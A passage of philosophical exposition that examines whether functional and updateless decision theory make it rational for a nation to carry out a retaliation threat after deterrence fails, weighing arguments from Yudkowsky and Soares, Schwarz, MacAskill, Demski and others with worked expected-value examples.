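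A decision function is the rule that determines how an agent acts, given her beliefs, goals and observations. Yudkowsky and Soares think of a person's own reasoning as one implementation of such a function, and they think that a good predictor has an accurate representation of it in his head. They compare the person and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 if they work properly, although neither influences the other. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it, meaning that both would behave differently if the function had a different output.

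Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, but mere correlation is not. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The gene in the liquorice example is correlated with a person's choice but does not compute what he will choose. FDT, like CDT, therefore gives him no reason to avoid liquorice.

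Yudkowsky and Soares state the two theories in parallel. An agent who has made observation x chooses the act a that maximises the following quantity:

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected utility given what follows the bar, P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, changes everything that depends on it to match, and leaves the rest as it was. In the CDT formula, the agent varies her physical act, and only its effects change, whereas in the FDT formula she varies the output of her decision function, so any accurate prediction of that output changes too.

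CDT and FDT also use the observation x differently. A CDT agent adds x to her beliefs and works out what is best given that x is true. An FDT agent uses x only to identify which output she is choosing, the one her function returns for the input x. She doesn't assume in her calculation that x happened, because her choice of output may affect how likely x was to happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a problem from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*. An agent faces two transparent boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, predicted that the agent would take only B on seeing it full. The agent sees that B is full. On CDT and EDT she should take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. On FDT she compares two outputs for the input "full". If her function returns "take only B", she can expect $990,010,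 because the predictor will almost certainly have filled the box. If it returns "take both", she can expect $11,000, because B will almost certainly be empty. So on FDT she should take only B, even though she can already see the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this problem includes "OBS = full", which suggests that the agent takes the full box as given. But their calculation doesn't use that condition, and their general definition of FDT omits it. If the agent did condition on the full box, she would again be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000.

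### A worked example of deterrence

The same steps apply to N. Peace is worth 0, an attack without retaliation is worth −100, and an attack followed by retaliation is worth −150. The attacker reads N's policy correctly with probability a, whichever policy N has, and he attacks only if he reads "will not retaliate".

If N's policy is to retaliate, he attacks only when he misreads it, which happens with probability 1 − a, so the policy's expected value is −150(1 − a). If N's policy is not to retaliate, he attacks whenever he reads it correctly, so the expected value is −100a. Retaliating is the better policy when −150(1 − a) is greater than −100a, which simplifies to a > 0.6.

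| Attacker's accuracy (a) | Policy of retaliating | Policy of holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −75 | −50 |
| 0.6 | −60 | −60 |
| 0.9 | −15 | −90 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 |

Suppose that a is 0.9 and that the attack comes anyway. On CDT, N takes the attack as given and compares −150 for retaliating with −100 for holding its fire, so it should hold its fire. EDT gives the same figures. On UDT, N follows the policy worth −15 and retaliates.

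Under FDT, N considers what its function should return for the input "attacked". If the function returns "retaliate", there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker reads this correctly and does not attack, and a 10 per cent chance that he misreads it, attacks and suffers retaliation. The expected value is −15. If the function returns "hold fire", there is a 90 per cent chance of an attack that N leaves unanswered, so the expected value is −90. FDT therefore implies that N should retaliate if attacked, even though retaliating then yields −150 and holding fire would yield −100.

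A policy-evaluating agent will not retaliate if it would lose too much by doing so. If N loses L from an attack alone and K from an attack followed by retaliation, retaliating is the better policy only when the attacker's accuracy, a, is greater than K/(K + L). At 90 per cent accuracy, K must therefore be less than nine times L. If retaliation brought N's losses to 1,000, the attacker would have to be right about 91 per cent of the time for retaliation to be the better policy. The size of K stops mattering only if the attacker is infallible, because N would then never have to retaliate.

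### Which part of the theory makes the difference

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. To find out which one changes the verdict on retaliation, we can separate them using the mechanised causal graphs described in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. For a decision, the second node is the agent's decision rule or policy.

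For N, the graph has arrows from N's decision rule to the attacker's reading, from the reading to the attack, and from the attack to N's decision. Another arrow runs directly from the rule to the decision, since the rule determines what N does when attacked. Under CDT, N treats the attack as known and varies only the decision, which leaves the attacker's reading unchanged. Under FDT, N varies the rule, and both the reading and the later decision change with it.

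The graph also shows that the attack can depend on N's response to it without circularity. The attacker reads a rule that specifies the response to an attack whether or not one ever comes, so he doesn't need to see the retaliation itself. MacDermott and colleagues recommend setting up every such problem this way. If a prediction had to match the decision itself, an agent who could see the prediction might do the opposite, leaving no consistent description of what happened.

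They describe FDT as CDT with two changes. One is updatelessness, which means choosing a decision rule without conditioning on observations. The other is a broader notion of causation, in which an agent's rule has logical consequences as well as physical ones. Either change can be made without the other, and EDT also has an updateless version, so there are six theories. With a at 0.9, the theories disagree as follows about what N should do after an attack.

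| Theories | Takes the attack as given? | Retaliate | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, EDT and updateful FDT | Yes | −150 | −100 |
| Updateless CDT, updateless EDT and FDT | No | −15 | −90 |

Updateful FDT keeps the broader notion of causation but conditions on what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier published version of FDT that did this. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as choosing one output for the current observation, and warn against confusing this with updating on the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but use the simpler one because the difference doesn't affect their examples.

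Retaliation therefore counts as rational because of updatelessness. An agent with a conventional view of causation would reach the same conclusion if she chose her policy without updating, provided that her policy physically caused the attacker's reading. The broader notion of causation matters when the attacker's reading has some other source.

### From refusing blackmail to carrying out threats

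Dai's 2009 post contains no threats, and the agents in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples receive threats rather than make them. In one example, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

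A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays when the demand arrives, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A victim who follows FDT refuses. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the victim should refuse even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If such mistakes happened more than once in a thousand cases, she should pay.

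This victim is one of Parfit's threat-ignorers, and FDT makes her refusal rational in much the same way that it makes N's retaliation rational. But the victim hasn't threatened anybody, and the blackmailer never has to decide whether to carry out her own threat, because the program does it for her. Concluding from this example that N should retaliate requires applying FDT to a case that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss.

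In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a version of UDT that works by searching for proofs. It takes the possible outcomes in order, from best to worst, looks for a policy that provably leads to each, and selects the first policy it finds. In their blackmail case, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0 for no blackmail, −100 for paying and −150 for refusing after the blackmail has begun. The search starts with 0 and finds a proof that a policy of refusing leads to it, because the blackmailer would foresee the refusal and leave the agent alone. No such proof exists for a policy of paying, so the search selects refusal. N's outcomes have the same values, and if its attacker never misreads it, the same search selects retaliation.

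Proponents of UDT have also drawn the conclusion directly. In one of their examples, Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Alice's strategy is to follow through and Bob's is not to steal, they are in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing strategy alone. But game theorists usually also require subgame perfection, which means that each player's strategy must be best from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. Alice's strategy fails this condition because, if Bob did steal, she would lose by hunting him down. UDT drops the condition. So long as people rarely steal from those who follow through, Alice seldom incurs that loss, and the policy is worth having.

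Proponents sometimes say that it is rational for Alice to be the sort of person who follows through. Parfit could agree, since he thinks it can be rational to become a threat-fulfiller. But UDT has no separate test for acts, so it also implies that if the best policy is for Alice to hunt Bob down after a theft, doing so is rational.

The calculation does not depend on whether a threat is defensive. Parfit's villain could apply it to his bomb threat, and if his victims nearly always gave in, his best policy might include blowing up the island when one of them refused. Whether they would give in depends on how they make decisions. The example of N leaves this out because it gives the attacker a fixed strategy.

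### The argument that the paradox dissolves

With a at 0.9, the case for saying that N no longer faces a paradox is as follows:

1. What it is rational for an agent to do after an observation is whatever output for that observation has the highest expected utility on the prior, counting everything that depends on the output.
2. The attacker's reading of N and N's conduct after an attack both depend on what N's decision function returns for the input "attacked".
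3. If the function returns "retaliate", N's expected utility on the prior is −15. If it returns "hold fire", it is −90.
4. So if N observes an attack, it is rational for N to retaliate.
5. It is also rational for N to be a nation that would retaliate, since this is what brings its prospects up from −90 to −15.
6. So N does not have to become irrational, or do anything irrational, in order to deter the attacker.

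This argument rejects the first of Kavka's three incompatible claims, that retaliating after the attack would be irrational. N can then form the intention to retaliate without drugs, re-education or a machine, because N expects to have sufficient reason to act on it.

The first step is a claim about what rationality is, and it is the one Parfit would reject. The second is a factual claim about the attacker, and the third is arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the transparent boxes to give three arguments for the first step.

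They first point out that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to take one box if they could. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. They add that binding oneself requires foresight and often requires giving something up, whereas an agent who follows FDT gets the same benefit without doing either. N would certainly bind itself to retaliate if it could. But Lewis's reply to Gauthier applies here too, since binding oneself and retaliating are separate acts.

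Their second argument starts from an assumption economists generally make, that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. But an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full, while one who follows FDT would not, because seeing the box doesn't change what she does.

The third argument is that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments depend on it. They restrict the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what agents do or would do and not on which decision theory they use. N's problem is fair because the attacker cares only about whether N would retaliate. Schwarz, who rejects FDT, thinks its driving intuition is that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good the pattern is for the agent. Anyone who accepts that standard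 will find the difference between −15 and −90 impressive. Critics reply that it is the wrong standard for a nation that already knows it is under attack.

### How this differs from Gauthier's argument

Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier's 1994 paper with the idea of choosing global policies. UDT does resemble the theory in that paper, but Gauthier also used the paper to stop defending carrying out threats that had failed to deter. UDT does not apply the test that changed his mind, so on retaliation it agrees with the earlier theory he had given up.

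Under Gauthier's later theory, the farmer should break his word if exchanging help turns out to be worth 0, so his neighbour refuses to deal with him. But if she can tell what his policy is, always honouring the assurance has an expected value of 6.4 to him on the prior, against 5 for harvesting alone. Under UDT, he should therefore return her help even if the exchange turns out to be worth 0, so she has reason to accept his assurance.

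The more important difference is how the theories connect the deterrent to the act. In Gauthier's 1984 argument, the act is rational because a separate disposition is rational, so Parfit could dismiss the act as an unwelcome side-effect. On FDT, N evaluates only the output of its function for the input "attacked". That output appears both in the attacker's reading of N and in what N does, so the act does not inherit its rationality from a separate disposition.

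N's situation can be written as one of Dai's programs. The attacker first runs N's decision function on the input "attacked" and misreads the result one time in ten. He attacks if he reads "hold fire". If he attacks, the world runs the same function on the same input, and N does whatever it returns. N can't make the function return "retaliate" the first time and "hold fire" the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare imagining otherwise to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

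This explains why N can't have the deterrent without the act, but it doesn't show that the act is rational. Parfit could accept that any function good enough to deter the attacker will also make N retaliate, and conclude that the function sometimes produces irrational acts. Ruling that out still requires the first step of the argument.

FDT does, however, deal with two problems in earlier attempts. The first is that resolute choice requires an earlier plan, which an FDT agent doesn't need. When the attack comes, she works out what her function should return for that input, and an attacker who understood her well enough could have worked it out in advance.

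The other problem is MacIntosh's reversion problem, in which holding fire becomes the best disposition as soon as the missiles land. In MacDermott and colleagues' terms, N evaluates its decision rule under Gauthier's 1984 theory but can still condition on the attack. They point out that choosing a rule while conditioning on what one has observed hardly ever differs from choosing an act. N would compare −150 with −100 in both cases. UDT and FDT avoid reversion because N doesn't condition on the attack. This doesn't show that N has good reason to leave the attack out, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend with their three arguments.

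### What the attacker has to be reading

All this assumes that the attacker responds to what N would do if attacked. If he goes by N's announcements instead, he is responding to a different output of N's decision function, and N's best policy is to announce that it will retaliate but not do so if attacked. A bluff that works nine times in ten is worth −10, which is better than −15. FDT gives N no reason to be sincere when a bluff would be enough, so the argument needs some transparency, just as Kavka's and Parfit's examples do.

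For FDT to recommend retaliation, the attacker's prediction must depend on N's policy as well as being accurate. Suppose that 90 per cent of nations hold their fire when attacked, and that an attacker who knows this assumes that every nation will. His predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, but he would attack N whatever its policy was. Retaliating would not deter him and would leave N worse off by 50, so under FDT N should hold its fire. The 0.9 in the worked example must therefore mean that the attacker would probably have made a different prediction if N's policy had been different.

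Updateless CDT is enough to make retaliation rational when the attacker learns about N's policy from its physical effects, such as the minutes of meetings. It is not enough in a case described by Soares and Fallenstein, where a blackmailer obtains an AI system's original source code and uses it to predict how the system will respond to a demand. The system's later decision has no physical effect on that copy, so refusing can't influence the prediction, and updateless CDT recommends paying. A system that follows UDT refuses, because the copy computes the same function and would return the same answer. By the same reasoning, N could deter an attacker who had studied only an old blueprint of its command system, as long as N still made its decisions the way the blueprint described.

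Most attackers have only a rough idea of how their opponent thinks, not a copy of the opponent's decision procedure, and it is hard to say how much of that idea would change if the opponent's function had a different output. If a function returns "hold fire" for a certain input, asking what would have happened if it had returned "retaliate" means reasoning about a logical impossibility, like a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They assume the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her function, and admit that nobody yet knows how to construct one from observation and experiment.

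Replacing the graph with a search for proofs creates other problems. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "low". Because it provably never returns "medium", the statement "if it returns 'medium', the best outcome follows" is trivially true, and the search may recommend "medium" even when "high" would be better. They note that UDT avoids this error when it evaluates its own choices, but the search still needs proofs about each policy's outcome. N would rarely have such a proof about a human attacker who relies on spies' reports and guesswork. It would have to estimate how closely the attacker's reading of N follows N's actual reasoning. With the payoffs in the example, whether N should retaliate depends on whether that estimate puts a above or below 0.6.

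## Is carrying out the threat rational once deterrence has failed?

If the attacker predicts N's response correctly 90 per cent of the time, a policy of retaliating has an expected value of −15 for N, compared with −90 for a policy of not retaliating. Once an attack has happened, however, retaliating gives N −150 and not retaliating gives it −100. Both sides of the debate accept these figures. Defenders of UDT and FDT say that N should still retaliate after an attack because retaliating was the better policy beforehand, while their critics say that it should not because retaliating is now the worse option. They disagree about whether an agent should do whatever is best on the prior, even when she knows that it is now worse for her.

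One of the critics' best-known examples is about giving in to blackmail, and another involves no threat. Because neither is about carrying out a threat, the objections may be stronger or weaker in N's case.

### A blackmailer who asks for a dollar

Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will respond, though not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmail. Schwarz thinks it is obvious that you should pay. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz objects that you have already received the demand, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

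One of Schwarz's readers objected that FDT doesn't always favour refusing, because a fallible blackmailer will sometimes approach people who would refuse. This is correct. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is less than one hundred-thousandth as likely to approach a refuser as a payer. Schwarz agreed that the verdict depends on how the blackmailer makes mistakes, but his argument only requires that a reliable enough blackmailer is possible, and one clearly is.

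The same objection applies to N, since peace is no longer an option once the missiles have landed, and it is harder to dismiss in N's case. Defenders of FDT often reply that its followers almost never find themselves in such situations, and one commenter told Schwarz that the situations were logically impossible. That would be true if the blackmailer never made mistakes, but N's attacker errs often enough that one in ten nations with a policy of retaliating will have to act on it.

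Refusing blackmail also has an appeal that retaliation lacks. The person who refuses keeps his dollar and leaves the blackmailer with nothing, and many people would admire him for standing firm. N gains nothing by retaliating and kills millions of people. Parfit's villain is even harder to admire. FDT gives an extortionist the same kind of reason to carry out his threat as it gives his victim to refuse, which matters to anyone who accepts its verdict on blackmail because resisting extortion seems right.

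The objection is also somewhat weaker than Schwarz's example suggests. The example is striking because ruin is so much worse than losing a dollar, but FDT can recommend such a lopsided choice only if the predictor is almost perfect. If the attacker predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, FDT won't recommend carrying out the threat when doing so would multiply N's losses by more than nine. Almost perfect predictors are very rare, so the sacrifices FDT recommends are usually smaller.

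Schwarz says you would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares say you would be irrational to pay. Neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, and Schwarz doesn't claim that this example refutes FDT.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill supports the critics' verdict with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each option would bring her, she should choose the option with the highest utility. With no uncertainty left, she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to decide.

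He tests FDT against this principle with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and left it empty otherwise. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right-hand box and so put the bomb in the left. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

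FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, even though it contains the bomb. Always taking the right-hand box costs $100 each time, while always taking the left-hand box costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, in which case you burn to death. Taking the left-hand box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. CDT and EDT both favour paying the $100. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of its rivals.

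N violates Guaranteed Payoffs too if it retaliates, because it knowingly chooses −150 over −100. MacAskill points out that a similar principle could cover agents who are almost certain, which would meet the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything. N's case is also more ordinary than MacAskill's bomb case. Someone facing the bomb might reasonably suspect that they had been misinformed about the predictor, because a false story is far more likely than a mistake that happens once in a trillion trillion cases. N has no such reason for doubt, since its attacker is wrong one time in ten.

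Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, defends the recommendation to take the bomb. He compares an agent who does so to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and loses. The gambler can't call the bet irrational just because he now knows he lost. Demski thinks a decision problem has to include some account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a choice by how well agents who would make it do in the whole process. MacAskill's own description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that almost everyone who would take the left-hand box finds it empty.

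Critics can accept that the comparison shows the policy was a good bet. But N still has a decision to make, unlike a gambler who has already put down his stake. N is more like someone who bet on credit, lost, and could now slip away without paying. The odds explain why he was right to bet, and perhaps nobody would have accepted his bet if he had been the sort of person to slip away. Whether he now has a reason to pay is a separate question, much as Lewis separated forming an intention from acting on it.

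MacAskill also objects to using the prior as a standard. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tried both and found that you prefer hummus. He says that on the prior you should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski's answer is convincing. A policy can assign different acts to different discoveries, and the policy of eating whichever sandwich you turn out to like does better on the prior than always eating avocado. UDT uses new information in the normal way when an agent's response to it affects only the situation she is in. The problem arises when someone has acted on a prediction of her response, as N's attacker has.

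MacAskill's remaining objections are about which predictions depend on an agent's decision. Someone who knew only that Scots tend to take one box and English people two could predict choices better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. FDT seems to ignore this kind of correlation. But MacAskill sees no sharp line between relying on such a tendency and modelling a person, so a tiny change in the predictor's method could reverse which choice is rational under FDT.

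He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If a minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators are doing the same thing, and otherwise they are not. Demski replies that a small change can reverse CDT's recommendations as well, and that other tasks, such as judging whether an organism is suffering, also require us to know what systems are computing.

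These objections are weaker when applied to deterrence. An attacker may learn N's policy from its physical effects, such as orders to missile crews. In that case, updateless CDT favours retaliation without relying on any claim about shared algorithms. Guaranteed Payoffs is an equally strong objection to updateless CDT and to FDT.

### Why the prior should still matter

Parfit asked why a deterrer should still be faithful to her threat after it has failed. This question has less force against functional decision theory (FDT), because an agent who follows FDT needs no earlier plan and so isn't being faithful to one.

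But Parfit could raise a similar question about her calculation, which gives a 90 per cent weight to peace although she knows that there is no peace. Why should a benefit in circumstances that never came about count in favour of an act that will now do only harm? Calling the act the output of a function doesn't answer this, because it explains only how the response to an attack is connected with the chance of peace.

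Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a rational agent has to do best in the branch of events she is actually in. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they say that an FDT agent chooses the option with the best expected result even if this means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". They are right that rational choice does not guarantee a good result. A person who turns down a foolish bet may miss a fortune, but decision theorists would still say that she chose well.

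Expected utility theory evaluates options by averaging over possibilities that mostly won't happen, but in the usual version the agent can't yet rule these possibilities out. A driver insures her car against an accident because, for all she knows, she will have one. N, by contrast, would be taking account of the possibility of peace, which it knows didn't come about. The fact that a good bet can turn out badly therefore supports judging acts by their expected results, but it doesn't show that N should use the probabilities it had before the attack.

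### How to measure success

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most heavily on the claim that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. If so, it seems odd to call them irrational. Schwarz answers that whether they do better depends on how one measures success. One can compare how agents do when they face the same decision, however they came to face it. By that measure, someone who has received the blackmailer's letter does far better by following CDT. One can also take into account that different agents face different decisions. FDT then often does better, because its followers receive fewer letters.

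The same split appears in deterrence. Suppose 1,000 nations would retaliate if attacked and 1,000 would not, and each faces an attacker who predicts its response correctly 90 per cent of the time and attacks only when it expects no retaliation. About 100 of the retaliators are attacked, and each ends up at −150. About 900 of the others are attacked, and each ends up at −100. The retaliators do better as a group, but among the nations that are attacked, those that hold their fire do better.

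In an exchange with readers, Schwarz granted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population than purely selfish followers of CDT, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came about, though he admits he can't prove his test is better. Demski directly rejects this test by insisting on including the process that puts agents into a problem.

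Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz replies that a defender of CDT need not accept that the problem involving two boxes is fair. The outcome depends partly on what is already in the boxes, which the agent can't control. The same could be said of an attack that has already happened. To count N's problem as fair, one has to treat the attack as depending on N's response, which is already part of the case for FDT.

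MacAskill makes a related point in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more out of life. He replies that whether this is good news depends on what the parent knows. A parent who doesn't know what is in her daughter's boxes might hope that the daughter follows FDT or EDT, but a parent who does know, when the daughter doesn't, should hope that she follows CDT. Similarly, an ally who had heard nothing from N for a week could hope that N's leaders were the kind to retaliate. If the ally learned that the attack had already happened, it would hope that they were not, even though its concern for N was the same.

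Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes measuring a theory by the average utility people would receive if an official got a whole population to follow it, perhaps through education. He applies this measure to Newcomb's problem, the original version of the two-box problem, in which the agent can't see whether the million is there. CDT recommends taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough.

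On Sjölander's measure, the better theory depends on how much the predictor responds to the theory people follow. Let Δ be how much higher the probability of a "both boxes" prediction would be if people followed CDT rather than EDT. CDT does better when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better when Δ exceeds one-tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor relies only on things the theory doesn't affect, such as age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT does better.

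Sjölander doesn't consider FDT or threats, but his measure can easily be applied to N. Suppose that nations taught to retaliate would face a 10 per cent chance of attack, for an expected value of −15. Teaching them to hold their fire would be worse if it raised the chance of attack above 15 per cent, and better otherwise. An official could use this result to decide what to teach, and would find it more informative than a general claim that followers of FDT "win". But she is choosing which theory people should hold before anyone has attacked them. Sjölander says that the right measure depends on the perspective we adopt, and N's leaders, who have already been attacked, have a different perspective from hers.

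So the argument from success doesn't give critics a reason to accept the disputed premise. It shows that being a retaliator can be a great advantage, which Parfit said about threat-fulfillers in 1984. (Schwarz and MacAskill add that FDT would be a disadvantage wherever others punished people for following it.)

### Whether the attack is real

Some defenders of one-boxing try to show that even CDT can favour it. Their idea can be extended to N. To find out how N would respond to an attack, a very powerful attacker might run a detailed simulation of N in which the missiles have landed. The leaders in the simulation would see exactly what the real leaders would see, so if N's leaders see an attack, they can't be sure they are the real ones. If they are in the simulation, retaliating will convince the attacker to leave the real N alone. This is an ordinary effect of their act, so CDT takes it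 into account.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far this idea can go in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* ("anthropics" here means reasoning about where, or who, one might be). In Newcomb's problem, suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. On average you gain $499,500 by taking one box, so CDT recommends it.

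Suppose the attacker runs a perfect simulation of N 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so he predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time. Cooper and colleagues assign probabilities by Generalised Thirding, which makes the probability that you are in a situation proportional to the number of times you would expect someone with your policy to be in it. If N expects to retaliate, it can expect 0.8 simulated attacks and 0.1 real ones, so when it sees an attack, it should be 8/9 confident that the attack is simulated. Retaliating then has an 8/9 chance of saving the real N from a loss of 150 and a 1/9 chance of making things worse by 50. The average gain is about 128, so according to CDT, N should retaliate.

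In Cooper and colleagues' sense, CDT endorses a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else. They prove that, under certain conditions, CDT can always endorse the policy that is best in advance. But it can also endorse worse policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. In one version that they discuss, an agent plays against a twin whose chance of cooperating depends on her own. Her best policy in advance is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time. CDT can endorse this policy, but it can also endorse never cooperating, and even cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, which is the worst policy of all.

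N can run into the same problem. Suppose that the attacker simulates N only 30 per cent of the time, so that he is right 65 per cent of the time. Retaliating is still the better policy, with an expected value of −52.5 against −65 for holding fire. But if N expects to hold fire, it should expect real attacks more than twice as often as simulated ones. On seeing an attack, it should then be about 68 per cent confident that the attack is real, which makes holding fire slightly better on CDT. If N expects to retaliate, retaliating is better. Each policy is therefore rational on CDT if N expects to follow it, so N's doubts about whether it is simulated make retaliation permissible but not required.

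The proofs also require the predictor's behaviour to change smoothly with the agent's policy. If an attacker strikes whenever he puts the chance of retaliation below 50 per cent, a tiny change in N's policy could turn certain peace into certain war. Cooper and colleagues report that in some problems with sudden jumps, no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities will always allow CDT to endorse the best policy. They also assume that simulated and real agents randomise independently of each other, and show that the proofs need this assumption too.

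A more basic difficulty is that most attackers don't simulate anyone. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could do fairly well in Newcomb's problem by relying on statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories. He thinks people facing such a predictor should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. If a simulated mind would be conscious, a person facing that predictor couldn't tell whether she was the real participant, so she should take one box. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both cases.

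He does not discuss retaliation, but his reasoning suggests that N should not retaliate against an attacker who relies on spies and guesswork. It would have a reason to retaliate only against one who could recreate its leaders' thoughts. Cooper and colleagues mention that an agent should perhaps identify with any accurate prediction of her, even if nobody has simulated her, which would avoid this conclusion. This is hard to believe of a general's rough guess, which doesn't perceive missiles landing or deliberate about how to respond.

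Commenting on Bomb, Wei Dai notes that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If she saw no bomb, then anyone who does see one must be real, and UDT also recommends paying the $100. If she did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are real or the simulation. But suppose you care only about yourself, meaning whoever is having these experiences now. If you are the simulation, you will vanish as soon as you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, taking the left-hand box will kill you, so you should pay the $100. Dai says that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its utilities depend only on how the history of the world goes and not on which person in it is you. He thinks this matters less for an AI, since there seems to be no point in giving it such values.

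Whether N's leaders should retaliate in the simulation therefore depends on their aims. Leaders who care about the real N's population have a reason to retaliate, because they might be saving it. The people on Parfit's island care only about how their own lives go, so a simulated villain there gains nothing by helping the real one extort coconuts and has no reason to set off his simulated bomb.

Some of FDT's defenders use a looser version of the idea, in which the person facing blackmail might be merely hypothetical, and probably is if she refuses to pay. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He is right to separate this version from the one about simulations, because a simulation is an actual process that can affect what an attacker does, whereas a hypothetical person doesn't do anything.

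Even the version with real simulations doesn't support the disputed premise. It gives N a reason to retaliate by making N unsure whether deterrence has failed. If N learned that the attack was real, CDT would again favour not retaliating. Parfit's claim was about people who know that their act will be bad for them and good for nobody, and N's leaders don't know that in this version.

### One question or two

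MacAskill suspects the two sides have been answering different questions. CDT and EDT are about which acts are right. Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to ask which way of making decisions would serve an agent best over her life, and then call an act right if it conforms to that way of deciding. MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess, where a player wins by checkmate but will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate and ignores useful rules such as not bringing out the queen too early.

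MacAskill recommends a view he calls global CDT, which applies CDT separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else we might evaluate. On this view, it is best for N to be a nation that retaliates, but also best for N not to retaliate once it has been attacked. Parfit would have agreed. MacAskill dislikes the label "rational irrationality" because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, whereas he thinks the disposition is rational and the act is not. But Parfit also used the phrase to describe a rational disposition and an irrational act. MacAskill adds that FDT isn't the best way of making decisions either, since nobody could carry out its calculations from moment to moment, and people do much better with rough rules.

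Demski accepts that acts, policies and ways of making decisions are different things to evaluate, but thinks they ought to fit together. The best way of making decisions should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. He points out that agents who follow CDT or EDT would often choose to follow FDT in later problems if they could, while an agent who follows FDT would keep it. This is a real difference between the theories, and a theory that never recommended its own replacement would be convenient. But Parfit had already argued that it can be rational to make oneself believe something false. If so, a theory can be true even if it recommends that people stop believing it.

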